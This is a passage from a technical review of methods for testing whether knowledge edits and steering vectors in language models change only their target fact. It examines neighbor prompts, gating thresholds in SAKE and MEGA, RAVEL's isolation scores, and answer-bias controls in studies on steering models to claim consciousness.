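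Wang and colleagues traced much of the failure to attention. In an edited model, the last token of the prompt attends too much to the edited subject and too little to the rest of the text, and it copies the new answer from the subject. When they restored the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the edited answer fell by 54 percent on one test and by 90 percent on another.

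They also tested other facts about the edited subject, which CounterFact's neighbors leave out because they change only the subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model should not give New York as the tower's color. GPT-J often made this kind of error after ROME edits, preferring the true answer to the edited one on only 12 percent of such prompts, compared with 80 percent before the edit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*. They sampled 1,000 edits on Llama 3 8B and paired each with one fact about the same subject and one unrelated fact. Four editing methods preserved the same-subject facts markedly less well than the unrelated ones. They suggest that the model packs many attributes into one representation of the subject, so changing one attribute disturbs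 others.

Another criticism concerns the pass-or-fail scoring. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B at once. They repeated this five times, each time weakening the term that protects other knowledge. The share of neighbors that passed fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent, while the share of neighbor prompts on which the model's most probable token stayed the same fell from 95 to 74 percent. On GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, the pass rate changed more, by about 9 and 17 points, but the share of prompts with the same most probable token fell by nearly 40 points on both.

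RLEdit, another editing method in their comparison, did far more damage. Only 2.6 percent of the most probable tokens stayed the same after editing, yet 49 percent of the neighbors still passed. That is about the rate expected by chance, since a model that has lost all knowledge of a subject will still rank the right answer above the wrong one about half the time. An NS of 0.5 can therefore mean that the edit preserved half of the beliefs or none of them.

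Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit, instead of checking them against an answer key, using KL divergence and the overlap between the top 1, 5 or 10 tokens. Huang and colleagues now report these measures alongside the usual score. But a change in the top token may be a harmless change of wording, and looking only at the first token after the question ignores everything the model would have written later. These measures also count changes in every direction, so they can't show whether a neighbor moved toward Rome or in no particular direction.

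Measures with similar names can differ. Wang and colleagues define NM as the probability of the correct answer alone rather than a difference. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies neighborhood prompts to moral judgments, reports a "neighbourhood score" where higher is worse. One of its edits makes neglecting one's duties a sign of autonomy instead of irresponsibility, and the score measures how much "autonomy" spreads to other acts that should still be judged irresponsible.

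### Choosing neighbors the model already knew

The first change for steering, which also applies to weight edits, is to use only neighbor prompts whose answers the model already knows, because the others reveal almost nothing about whether its other beliefs changed. Before any edit, Liu and colleagues had another language model compare Llama 3's own answers with CounterFact's on 2,000 neighbor prompts, and the answers agreed on only 51 percent. On the rest, where Llama 3 did not know the fact, it still passed the neighborhood test 81 percent of the time, because passing requires only that it prefer the right answer to one particular wrong one.

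Cohen and colleagues keep only questions that the model got right beforehand, and this rule should therefore apply to neighbors too. The unsteered model should give free-form answers to several wordings of each neighbor question. It is better to measure the effect of steering on wordings that were not used to select the questions, because the selected wordings will be the ones on which the model happened to be most confident, and those answers are the hardest to flip.

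The test should combine CounterFact's ten neighbors with the rest of the Louvre battery, especially the facts about the Louvre itself, which Wang's and Zhang's results suggest are more fragile. Items whose true answer is already Rome are there to detect answer bias instead.

### Adding the vector to the neighbor prompts

ROME's altered weights apply to every prompt, so a researcher can test neighbors just by running them. With steering, the researcher chooses which prompts receive the vector. If only prompts about the Louvre receive it, every neighbor will pass because the model was not steered on those prompts. The researcher therefore has to add the vector to the neighbor prompts too, at the same layer and strength and at the matching token position.

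The matching position for the vector in a neighbor prompt depends on the method. A vector normally added at the last token of "Louvre" should be added at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", counting from the end of the name because names differ in length. One normally added at the last token of the prompt should be added at the last token of the neighbor prompt. If the method includes a gate, it makes sense to run the neighbor prompts once with the gate working and once with the vector forced on, so that the effects of the gate and the vector can be scored separately.

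The CounterFact+ prompts need four runs: with and without the added sentence, and with and without steering. Suppose that the sentence "The Louvre is in Rome" on its own raises the log-odds of Rome for the Eiffel Tower from −6.9 to −4.0. Steering then adds 4.7, which brings them to +0.7, and the model answers "Rome". On the plain prompt the same steering brought them only to −2.2, and the answer was still "Paris". A pass-or-fail score would show the added sentence exposing a hidden side effect. In fact the vector did exactly the same thing both times. What one wants is the extra shift:

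extra shift = [L(steered, sentence) − L(unsteered, sentence)] − [L(steered, plain) − L(unsteered, plain)]

Here it is 4.7 − 4.7 = 0. Values near zero are likely in some cases, because Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in log-odds. The same arithmetic could explain part of the widening gap between ROME and the unedited model on CounterFact+.

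A sentence that mentions the Louvre but not Rome, such as "The Louvre is an art museum", would remove recency bias from the comparison. Such a sentence is particularly useful if the method adds the vector only at the word "Louvre", because a plain prompt about the Eiffel Tower then contains no steered token and automatically gets a perfect score. When the Louvre appears earlier in the text, later tokens can attend to its altered activations and pick up "Rome" from them, much as they do in Wang and colleagues' edited models.

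### Reading shifts across doses

A weight edit usually produces one edited model to test, but a steering vector produces a different one at every dose. The doses should include zero and extend until the target belief stops changing or the output breaks down. That range differs between vectors, even within one model. When Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward five personas, the S-shaped curve held for multipliers from −3 to 3 on three of them, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 on the other two. Negative doses are worth including because a vector that pushes the model toward placing the Louvre in Rome should push it toward Paris when subtracted, and any neighboring beliefs that shift with it should also reverse direction.

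The neighbors' results belong next to the target's at each dose. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) points out that preservation is "inherently 100%" if the edit has no effect, and disregards preservation scores for edits that mostly failed. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, an editing method called WISE left 98 percent of the most probable tokens on neighbor prompts unchanged, far more than any other method. But it succeeded on only 18 percent of its targets, and the unedited model already scored 8 percent. Any steering vector at a low enough dose will also leave the neighbors unchanged while having little effect on the target.

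To compare the two results, divide each neighbor's log-odds shift by the target's shift at the same dose. In the invented example, this ratio is 4.6/4.9, or about 0.9. A ratio of 0 means the neighbor did not move, and a ratio of 1 means the vector moved that Paris landmark as much as the Louvre. Researchers should compare two vectors at doses that move their targets equally far, not at the same α. They should also report the individual shifts alongside the average, because if one neighbor moves by +3 and another by −3, the mean is zero even though both beliefs have changed.

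Log-odds cover only two answers, so NKL on the neighbor prompts and the total probability of Paris and Rome are still useful alongside them. Plain KL divergence isn't useful on the target prompt, because a successful intervention must change the distribution there. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, solve this for weight edits by leaving out the target token and rescaling the remaining probabilities before they compute the divergence. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, a standard fine-tuning method had a divergence of 15.9 on the edited prompts, or 9.0 with the target token left out. Their method, which penalizes changes to the other tokens, had 4.9 and 0.15. It also preserved 45 percent of the neighbors' original predictions, compared with 2 percent for the standard method, so neighbors are still a hard test for editing methods in 2026. For the Louvre, both Paris and Rome should be left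 out, since both should change. If the remaining divergence is large, the vector is also changing something else, which could be the probability of "Vatican" or the model's grammar.

### Asking in more than one format

Shih and colleagues found that some steering vectors push the model toward a particular word. CounterFact's sentence-completion prompts are poor at distinguishing this push from a changed belief, but true-or-false questions about the same fact can help. If steering has shifted the model's belief about the Eiffel Tower's location toward Rome, the log-odds of "true" should fall for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and rise for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". There is no obvious reason why a vector that only makes the word "Rome" more likely would do either.

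Neighborhood tests can also be multiple choice. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) turns CounterFact's edits into questions with four answers in random order: the true one, the injected false one and two other wrong ones. With four answers instead of two, a badly damaged model passes by luck about a quarter of the time rather than half. The extra wrong answers also help show whether the model's answer on a failed neighbor moved toward Rome in particular or just away from Paris.

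Changing the test format means reconsidering where to add the vector. The model predicts a city after the last token of "The Louvre is in" but a verdict after the last token of a true-or-false question, so a vector built at one of these positions may have little effect at the other. The last token of the subject's name is easier to use for comparisons because it appears in every format. Wherever the vector is added, the target needs testing in each format alongside its neighbors. If steering changes the model's answer about the Louvre in completions but not in true-or-false questions, then unchanged answers about the neighbors in true-or-false questions are no evidence of specificity, because the vector didn't change the target there either.

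## How steering methods score, and how much is owed to the gate

Several studies have changed single facts by intervening on a model's activations, then tested neighboring facts. The methods that score best on neighboring facts leave the model unsteered on most of those prompts, so these scores provide little evidence about the steering vectors themselves.

### REMEDI and the edited word

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced an early method of this kind, called REMEDI. To move London Bridge to Arizona, REMEDI averages the model's own activations for the phrase "is located in Arizona" into a vector h_attr. It then adds a transformed version of that vector to the activation at the last token of the bridge's name:

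z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

The researchers trained W and b on 5,000 CounterFact edits. The training rewarded GPT-J for giving the new answer and penalized it for giving the old one or for changing its predictions for the words in between. On 5,000 other edits, REMEDI succeeded 98.2 percent of the time. Its neighborhood score was a perfect 100, compared with 79.1 for ROME.

REMEDI scored 100 on CounterFact's neighbor prompts because it changes only the activation at the edited entity's name. The neighbor prompts don't contain that name, so the model ran unmodified on them. Two baselines that leave the activations alone also scored 100. One of them states the new fact in a sentence before the prompt. Adding such a sentence lowered even the unedited GPT-J's neighbor score in the CounterFact+ tests, so this baseline's neighbor prompts must have been run without it.

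The gap between REMEDI and ROME is also smaller than it looks. ROME scores 79.1, so about 21 percent of CounterFact's neighbors are wrong after its edits. The unedited GPT-J already gets about 17 percent wrong, so most of those errors were probably there before the edit. Hernandez and colleagues count the full 21 percent as related facts that ROME changed.

The formula suggests that the vector would also work if someone added it to a neighbor's name. The added term, W h_attr + b, depends on the entity only through whatever traces of it attention has carried into the phrase, and training made the term work on thousands of different entities. A vector for "is located in Rome" should therefore change where the model places the Eiffel Tower about as easily as where it places the Louvre, depending on which name the researcher adds it to.

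REMEDI's effects on the edited entity are more informative because the vector is always present there. After an edit changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J generated text in which he was born in Venice and studied in Rome. The edit didn't specify his birthplace, but working in opera is evidence that he came from Italy, so this is one of the contested cases where the right revision depends on background beliefs.

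In another experiment, the researchers gave everyday objects new features, such as making olives out of metal, and measured how the probability of other features changed. Features that people associate with the new one, such as shininess, gained 7.1 percentage points on average, while the object's original features gained 0.5 points and random features 0.2. The small average for the original features doesn't show that they were unchanged, because the changes had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, with some features rising and others falling. Some should fall, since a metal olive isn't edible.

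### RAVEL and the other attributes of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that always intervenes on the facts that should stay the same. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

The intervention copies part of one entity's activation into another's. For example, the model reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher saves the part of Tokyo's activation that supposedly encodes the continent. The model then reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the same part of Paris's activation with the saved one. If the model answers "Asia", the intervention has changed its target. The researcher repeats the swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak", where the answer should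 still be "French". The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the value of the entity copied from. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which the model still answers correctly about another attribute. RAVEL averages the two scores.

An intervention that does nothing scores 0 on cause and nearly 100 on isolation, for an average near 50. One that replaces everything about Paris with Tokyo scores 100 on cause and 0 on isolation, which also averages 50. An average of 50 can therefore mean that the intervention changed nothing or that it replaced the original entity completely, and distinguishing these cases requires the separate scores.

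On Llama 2 7B, copying the whole activation scored about 40. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored 47 to 49, no better than doing nothing. The best method scored 60.1 on entities it had not seen in training and 65.6 on new prompts. Its training rewarded isolation, and without that reward it scored about 57. Larger interventions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, much as a larger dose does in ordinary steering.

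RAVEL counts some correct revisions as failures of isolation. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, and Huang, Wu and colleagues themselves note that a city's country entails its continent. But people in Paris could still speak French after the move, an example given in *SAEBench* (2025), which uses RAVEL to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *HyperDAS* (2025) also adopts RAVEL's scores, and *MIB* (2025) uses a version limited to continent, country and language. In MIB, country was the hardest of the three to isolate for all five methods tested.

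### SAKE's map

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues designed *SAKE* to edit facts by steering. They argue that editing methods generalize poorly because they fit a single prompt, so SAKE represents a fact by a collection of prompts. For each CounterFact edit, a language model writes 100 paraphrases, each worded so that the next word should be the answer. For tests of logical consequences, it also writes 10 to 50 prompts whose answers follow from the edit, such as "The son of the US president is" for an edit that changes the president.

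SAKE then runs each prompt through the model in two forms. The plain form produces activations that lead to the old answer. The other form adds an instruction not to mention the old answer and to repeat a sentence containing the new one, so its activations lead to the new answer. SAKE records the activation at the last token after the last layer, which gives each edit a "source" cloud of points from the plain prompts and a "target" cloud from the prompts with the instruction.

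To get from one cloud to the other, SAKE uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. If both clouds are normally distributed, the best map has the form

m(h) = Ah + b, with b = μ_t − Aμ_s

where μ_s and μ_t are the means of the source and target clouds. The matrix A comes from their covariances, Σ_s and Σ_t:

A = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

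In one dimension, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. The map shifts and rescales the source cloud so that its center and spread match the target's. If the spreads are equal, A is the identity and the map adds μ_t − μ_s, which is ordinary difference-of-means steering.

The stretching matters mostly for paraphrases. On GPT-2 XL, adding μ_t − μ_s without stretching changed 85 percent of the targets but only 35 percent of the paraphrases. The full map changed 97 percent of the targets and 85 percent of the paraphrases.

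SAKE applies the map after the last layer, so no attention module or MLP can use the new location to infer anything else before the model produces the next word. If the model says the Louvre is in Italy, the map must have changed that answer directly. SAKE beats ROME on questions that combine the edited fact with another, scoring 50 percent against 39 on GPT-2 XL and 44 against 28 on Llama 2 7B. But SAKE's map was fitted to examples of such consequences, so these gains don't show that the model reasoned from a changed belief.

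### SAKE's threshold and scores

SAKE applies the map only when a prompt is close enough to the edit. It converts the prompt into a vector e(x) that summarizes the text, and measures the distance to the center c of the edit's own prompts. The gate opens if

‖e(x) − c‖ < ε

A larger ε catches more paraphrases but also lets in more neighbors. The researchers set ε to 6.75 for CounterFact and to 5.5 or 5.3 for RippleEdits.

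The SAKE paper compares SAKE with ROME and with ActAdd, which adds the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts. ActAdd normally steers every input, so the paper adds SAKE's gate to it "to ensure meaningful specificity scores". ROME has no separate gate. The table gives the percentage of tests each method passed. The first three columns of scores come from the first 2,000 CounterFact edits, and the last column comes from 885 RippleEdits edits to well-known subjects.

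| Model and method | Gate | Target | Paraphrases | Neighbors | Other facts about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | No | 99.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 39.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ActAdd | Yes | 85.0 | 29.8 | 82.8 | 50.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | Yes | 97.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | No | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, ActAdd | Yes | 90.1 | 33.7 | 81.5 | 59.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | Yes | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 56.9 |

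SAKE is much better than ActAdd at changing paraphrases, but their neighbor scores are within about four points of each other on both models. ROME, which has no gate, preserved more neighbors on Llama than either.

All three methods do much worse on other facts about the same subject. The size of the drop is uncertain because the datasets and thresholds differ, and Scialanga and colleagues attribute some of the low scores to inconsistencies in RippleEdits. But one would expect a drop from a gate based on distance. "The Louvre's architect is" resembles "The Louvre is in" more closely than a prompt about the British Museum does, so it is more likely to open the gate. ROME has a similar weakness, because the model's representation of the subject triggers its correction.

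### Separating the gate from the vector

Scialanga and colleagues left out the specificity scores when they compared their full map with plain vector addition. They explain that specificity is "primarily defined by the scope detection mechanism", and both versions used the same gate.

Some arithmetic shows why. Let f be the share of neighbor prompts on which the gate opens, and d the share of those on which steering then changes the answer. If the score counts unchanged answers, then

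gated specificity = 1 − f × d

Without the gate, specificity would be 1 − d, assuming that the blocked prompts would respond like the ones that got through. If the gate opens on 15 percent of neighbors, a vector that changes the answer every time it is applied scores 85 percent, and one that changes it half the time scores 92.5 percent. Without the gate, they would score 0 and 50 percent. The gate therefore reduces the difference between the two vectors from 50 points to 7.5 and makes a completely unselective vector look selective.

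Results from MEGA, a 2026 successor to SAKE, make it possible to estimate d. Cao, Wang and Schütze introduced MEGA in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, which first examines how other editing methods change a model's computation. For each layer, they measured how much the attention module and the MLP raised or lowered the log-probability of an answer, before and after the edit. Most of the promotion of the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers. MEGA therefore applies a SAKE-style map across those layers instead of after the last one, and keeps SAKE's gate.

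On the same 120 CounterFact edits, MEGA's specificity was 0.87 on GPT-2 XL and 0.89 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.83 and 0.84 for SAKE. MEGA's gate used a threshold of 6.5, a little stricter than the 6.75 in SAKE's own experiments. If Cao and colleagues ran SAKE at 6.75, the stricter gate could explain part of MEGA's higher specificity.

They also tried steering different layers and components of GPT-2 XL. Weak interventions had a specificity near 100 percent. As the edits became more successful, specificity fell to 87.1 percent and stopped there, with nine different settings reaching exactly that figure. The natural explanation is that the gate opened on 12.9 percent of the neighbors and strong steering changed all of those. If so, the other scores imply a value of d for each setting.

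| Steered layers, GPT-2 XL | Successful edits | Gated specificity | Implied share of steered neighbors changed (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 25 | 17.5% | 99.2% | 6% |
| 30 | 63.3% | 93.7% | 49% |
| 15 to 40 | 99.2% | 87.1% | 100% (assumed) |

If this reading is right, the most successful setting has almost no selectivity apart from the gate, because a neighbor's answer changes when the gate lets it through. This may overstate the problem for the neighbors that the gate blocked, since they are less similar to the target and steering might have changed their answers less often. Running them with the gate forced open would show whether it does.

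The Llama 2 results are stranger, because eight settings all had a specificity of exactly 88.8 percent even though their success on the target ranged from 0 to 99.2 percent. Steering the MLPs in layers 13 to 31 produced none of the intended edits but still scored 88.8 percent. It probably changed the neighbors that passed the gate without moving them toward any particular answer.

The gate gave less protection to other facts about the same subject. In a test of 120 edits from RippleEdits, MEGA preserved only 32 percent of these facts on GPT-2 XL and 33 percent on Llama 2. Versions of MEGA that steered GPT-2 XL's MLPs almost never changed the target and preserved around 70 percent, so even an intervention with almost no effect doesn't score 100 percent on this test.

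### An ungated test on hierarchies

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) steered without a gate in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied hierarchies of places (Tokyo is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia), people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each parent concept, they computed a direction from a linear map between the model's activations for the child and for the parent. To make the model place an Indian city in Japan, they subtracted the "part of India" direction and added the "part of Japan" direction at the city's last token in every layer.

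An intervention counted as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one. On Llama 3.1 8B, 56 percent of interventions succeeded. Random directions of the same length succeeded 0.14 percent of the time, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on its length.

For the locality test, they added each vector to an input that belonged to neither concept. For example, they might test a vector for moving cities from India to Japan on a city in Turkey. They used only inputs that the model answered correctly without steering, and counted a side effect whenever steering made the answer wrong.

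| Source of the directions, Llama 3.1 8B | Success | Side effects | Side effects divided by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map from child to parent | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Average activation of each parent's children | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The linear map clearly beats the classifier, with much more success and only slightly more side effects. Its advantage over simple averaging is less clear, because its success and side effects are both three and a half times as high, which could mean that it only steers harder. Comparing the two at doses with equal success would show whether one is more selective. The ratios are also rough, because an intervention can succeed without making the new parent the model's top answer, while a side effect is counted only if the top answer changes.

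The test also leaves out the closest neighbors. The vector for moving a city from India to Japan is the same for every Indian city, apart from a scaling by the length of the activation. Steering Delhi as a neighbor of Mumbai is therefore the same operation as steering Delhi as a target, and it should "succeed" about as often. CounterFact's neighbors share the target's original answer in the same way, so on average around 56 percent of them should flip, compared with 21 percent in the locality test. Adding the vector only at Mumbai's token would hide this, as it does with REMEDI.

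Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing a place's immediate parent, such as its country, changes its region and continent accordingly. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, its region should still be Eastern Asia. If it moves to France, its region should become Western Europe and its continent Europe. Regions and continents that should stay the same did so 85 percent of the time. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent.

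In roughly at least a third of cases, Europe overtook Asia even though France had not overtaken Japan. If the model had worked out the continent from the new country, the continent shouldn't change so much more often than the country, so the "part of France" direction probably pushes the model toward Europe directly. Sakata and colleagues likewise caution that their results don't show a change passing step by step up the hierarchy.

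The same method can produce a selective vector in one model and an unselective one in another. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, Llama responded selectively to its translation vector, while Qwen responded to its past-tense vector but also to several other structured directions of the same size. The tasks differed as well as the models, but the result is a good reason to measure each vector's specificity instead of inferring it from the method.

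### When the gate should count

If the goal is a deployed model that tells users the Louvre is in Rome, it doesn't matter whether the gate or the vector keeps its answers about the Eiffel Tower unchanged. The gate is part of the product, so the gated score is the right one to report, but it should come from realistic questions. SAKE's threshold differed between the two datasets, and a deployed system can't set its threshold that way because users' questions don't come from a known dataset. A deployed system may also hold hundreds of edits, each with its own center, so a question about a neighboring fact could wrongly open any of hundreds of gates, compared with only one when edits are tested one at a time.

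A gate can also be too strict. If a model is steered to believe the Louvre is in Italy, it should also place the Mona Lisa there. The gate then has to open on a question about the painting that never mentions the Louvre. A stricter threshold protects neighboring beliefs but leaves more of these consequences unchanged, so a practical evaluation has to report both effects.

When the goal is instead to validate a belief representation, the claim is that a particular direction carries the model's belief about where the Louvre is. A gate can produce the predicted pattern even if that claim is false. For example, a program could recognize questions about the Louvre's location and make the model answer "Rome". It would change the target, handle any paraphrase it recognized and leave every neighbor alone, without containing any information about how the model represents locations. Only applying the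 vector to the neighbors, bypassing the gate, can distinguish such a program from a vector that is itself selective.

Forcing a gate open is usually simple. *GAPS* (2026) describes many of them with one formula, in which a number between 0 and 1 scales the steering:

h′ = h + g(h) αv

In CAST, g is 0 or 1 depending on how well the current activation aligns with a "condition" direction. In DSAS, g is the output of a probe, so the steering becomes stronger as the probe detects more of the unwanted behavior. To test either method without its gate, the researcher sets g to 1 on every prompt. GAPS gates each entry of the vector separately, using one fixed mask and another that depends on the current activation. For an ungated test of GAPS, the researcher can keep the fixed mask, which is effectively part of the vector, but must set the other to let every entry through.

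The choice of token position is harder to classify. A model may well store "in Rome" as an attribute of whichever entity's token carries it. If so, a vector that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when added to the Eiffel Tower's token acts just as the model's own representation would. The result would still rule out the claim that the vector encodes the whole proposition "The Louvre is in Rome", but not the narrower claim that it encodes a location and the token supplies the subject.

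That narrower claim can be tested without the gate. In RAVEL's isolation test, the intervention stays in place while the model answers questions about the Louvre's architect or what type of museum it is. Another test uses a neighbor prompt that mentions the Louvre first, and adds the vector only at that word. If the model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, it has applied the new location only to the Louvre.

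## Belief change or a bias toward one answer

A vector that needs no gate may still not have changed any belief. Suppose steering makes a model more likely to answer "true" to the statement "The Louvre is in Rome". If the model also became more likely to answer "true" to unrelated false statements, such as "The Sydney Opera House is in Cairo", the shift may be no more than a bias toward that answer, and we can't conclude that the model now gives the Louvre statement a higher probability.

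To make this more exact, let L_i be the log-odds of "true" over "false" for statement i. Steering changes them by

ΔL_i = α(b + s_i)

where b is a push toward "true" that every statement receives, and s_i is the part specific to statement i. A test of the target alone measures only the sum, so any mixture of b and s_i fits the result. A clean relation between dose and log-odds doesn't help. Bigelow and colleagues derive the constant effect of each unit of dose by assuming that the steering vector is parallel to the weights that turn activations into an answer. A vector that changed a belief and a vector that favored a word could therefore produce the same straight line.

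### Steering models to claim consciousness

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, investigated whether training models to deny being conscious also changes their answers about other minds. They computed a difference-of-means vector from most of a collection of 3,096 prompts and responses, in which the response either claims or denies consciousness. They added this vector at one layer and every token position in Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models, then had the models rate from 0 to 10 how far various things have minds, feelings or intentions.

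| What the models rated | Average before steering | Average after steering |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 |
| Technology, such as cars and television sets | 1.88 | 6.82 |
| Mountains, the ocean, the wind and similar things | 2.26 | 6.99 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 |

Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale, and average belief in 13 supernatural or disputed things rose from 1.20 to 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3. The change seemed specific, since ratings for humans hardly moved and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's claims about its own mind are linked to its beliefs about other minds and to its spiritual beliefs.

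An answer bias would also explain much of this. The ratings for humans started at 7, and the ratings for every category finished near 7. A push toward ratings of about 7 would have raised all the low ratings and left those for humans unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B, the rating for humans fell from 7.72 to 6.84, while the rating for technology rose from 0.01 to 6.02. Llama's results fit this explanation less well, because its rating for humans rose from 6.91 to 7.58.

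The supernatural items converged even more closely. Before steering, their averages ranged from 0.84 for vampires to 1.82 for hypnotism. When each item's reported shift is added to its starting value, all 13 fall between 2.05 and 2.16, where 2 means "probably does exist". Vampires ended at 2.12 and hypnotism at 2.11. A person who had become more spiritual would probably still be surer of hypnotism, which is a real practice, than of vampires.

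MMLU can't rule out this kind of bias, because its answers are the letters A to D and a push toward high ratings or affirmative answers would barely affect them. Kim and colleagues also chose the dose so that MMLU accuracy would stay within 4 points of its original value, so the small loss partly reflects their selection. Among the candidate vectors and doses, they favored those that raised the model's self-ratings most, which an answer bias could do as easily as a change in belief. Steering lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on HI-ToM, a test of reasoning about what characters think other characters think, although Kim and colleagues describe this ability as unimpaired.

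Some evidence supports Kim and colleagues' interpretation. In a separate experiment, they removed the direction that makes the models refuse harmful requests. This raised the same ratings about half as much, although the data used to find that direction contained almost nothing about minds. This isn't decisive, because a model that refuses less might also deny less. They also gave the models 95 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Some items have reversed wording, such as "I hardly ever expect things to go my way", so a simple push toward "agree" should make the model sound more pessimistic on them. Kim and colleagues write that steering moved responses in a positive direction across all items, but they don't report the reversed items separately. If the claim holds for those items, it counts against such a push.

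They had written questions that pair the same subjects with non-mental properties, such as whether the average robot has durability. But they used these only to compare directions inside the model, not to test the effect of steering. Most of the properties were also ones the subjects actually have, so ratings would have started high and had little room to rise.

### Passports and driver's licenses

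*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), a study of how models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, includes the missing control. Guan wanted a vector that would raise spiritual belief, and rebuilt the consciousness vector from the same public data for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Guan then asked the models about mental attributes, such as having feelings, and about plainly false attributes unrelated to minds, such as holding a passport or a driver's license. In Qwen, switching from subtracting the vector to adding it moved ratings of the mental attributes by 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 9, and ratings of the false ones by 3.4. General-knowledge accuracy stayed the same. In Llama, ratings of the two kinds of attribute also moved by almost the same amount.

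Guan attributes this to the data, in which nearly every pair concerns a mental attribute. In those pairs, "yes, I am conscious" and "yes, I have the attribute you mention" always occur together, so subtracting the averages can't separate them. Validating only with questions about mental attributes can't reveal the problem either.

Passports are imperfect controls, because a human would have both feelings and a passport. If the vector made the model believe it was human, having a passport would follow from that belief, and claiming one would be a sign of a real change in belief. Attributes that both people and language models lack, such as gills or a diesel engine, would avoid this ambiguity.

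Another of Guan's results is hard to explain by the model seeing itself as human, because the claims tested were not about the model. Adding the vector to Llama raised its credence in claims about a fictional village, even though no one vouched for them. Its credence rose by 22 points out of 100 for natural explanations, such as goat pens causing a fever, and by 38 for spiritual ones. However, a third of the replies never reached a final answer, so the vector may have been added too strongly.

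The original results therefore have two possible explanations. Claiming consciousness may have changed the models' beliefs about other minds and the supernatural, or the vector may have made them affirm almost anything. Guan's test was exploratory and used different models, so it doesn't show that the vectors in the first study were also unselective. But the same data and nearly the same recipe gave an unselective vector in both models Guan tried, so the first explanation needs more evidence before it is accepted. Testing the three original models on the items about gills and diesel engines, at the original doses, would take little work and help show which explanation is right.

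### Testing a repair on rules that weren't broken

A steering vector can also appear to repair a model's reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time. It correctly answered that "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it also answered that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice". On 16,384 items, it got 99.7 percent of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

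The researchers computed a steering vector as the difference between the average activations on contradiction items that ended in a correct answer and on those that ended in a wrong one. They added it at layer 13 of 16, using a gate to apply it only to the rules the model got wrong. Accuracy on those rules rose from 0 to 100 percent, with no side effects on the other rules. But every correct item in their data ended in the word "contradiction" and every wrong one in the word "entailment", so the vector almost certainly captured the difference between those two words.

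Their test, Cross-Rule Transfer, has four steps:

1. Find rules that the unsteered model already handles, with at least 95 percent accuracy.
2. Apply the vector to those rules without a gate.
3. Count how many answers become wrong, and how many of the wrong answers are the label that the vector was meant to produce.
4. If accuracy holds, treat the vector as a possible repair. If it collapses toward that label, treat it as an answer bias.

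On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, and the model wrongly labeled all 298 missed items as contradictions. The problem also appeared with a vector built from failures on MNLI, a collection of less artificial sentence pairs. That vector lowered accuracy to 35.4 percent on rules the model already applied correctly.

Yuan and Vlachos then added a constant of 3 to the logit of the favored label, without changing the activations. With the gate, this also scored 100 percent. Without the gate, the constant and the vector each gave 68.3 percent accuracy on the full set, and their scores on three other reasoning tests were identical. Some of this agreement is expected, because the researchers chose the constant to match the vector's measured effect on the logits. The scores on the other tests are also weak evidence of similarity if both interventions just produced the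 same label every time.

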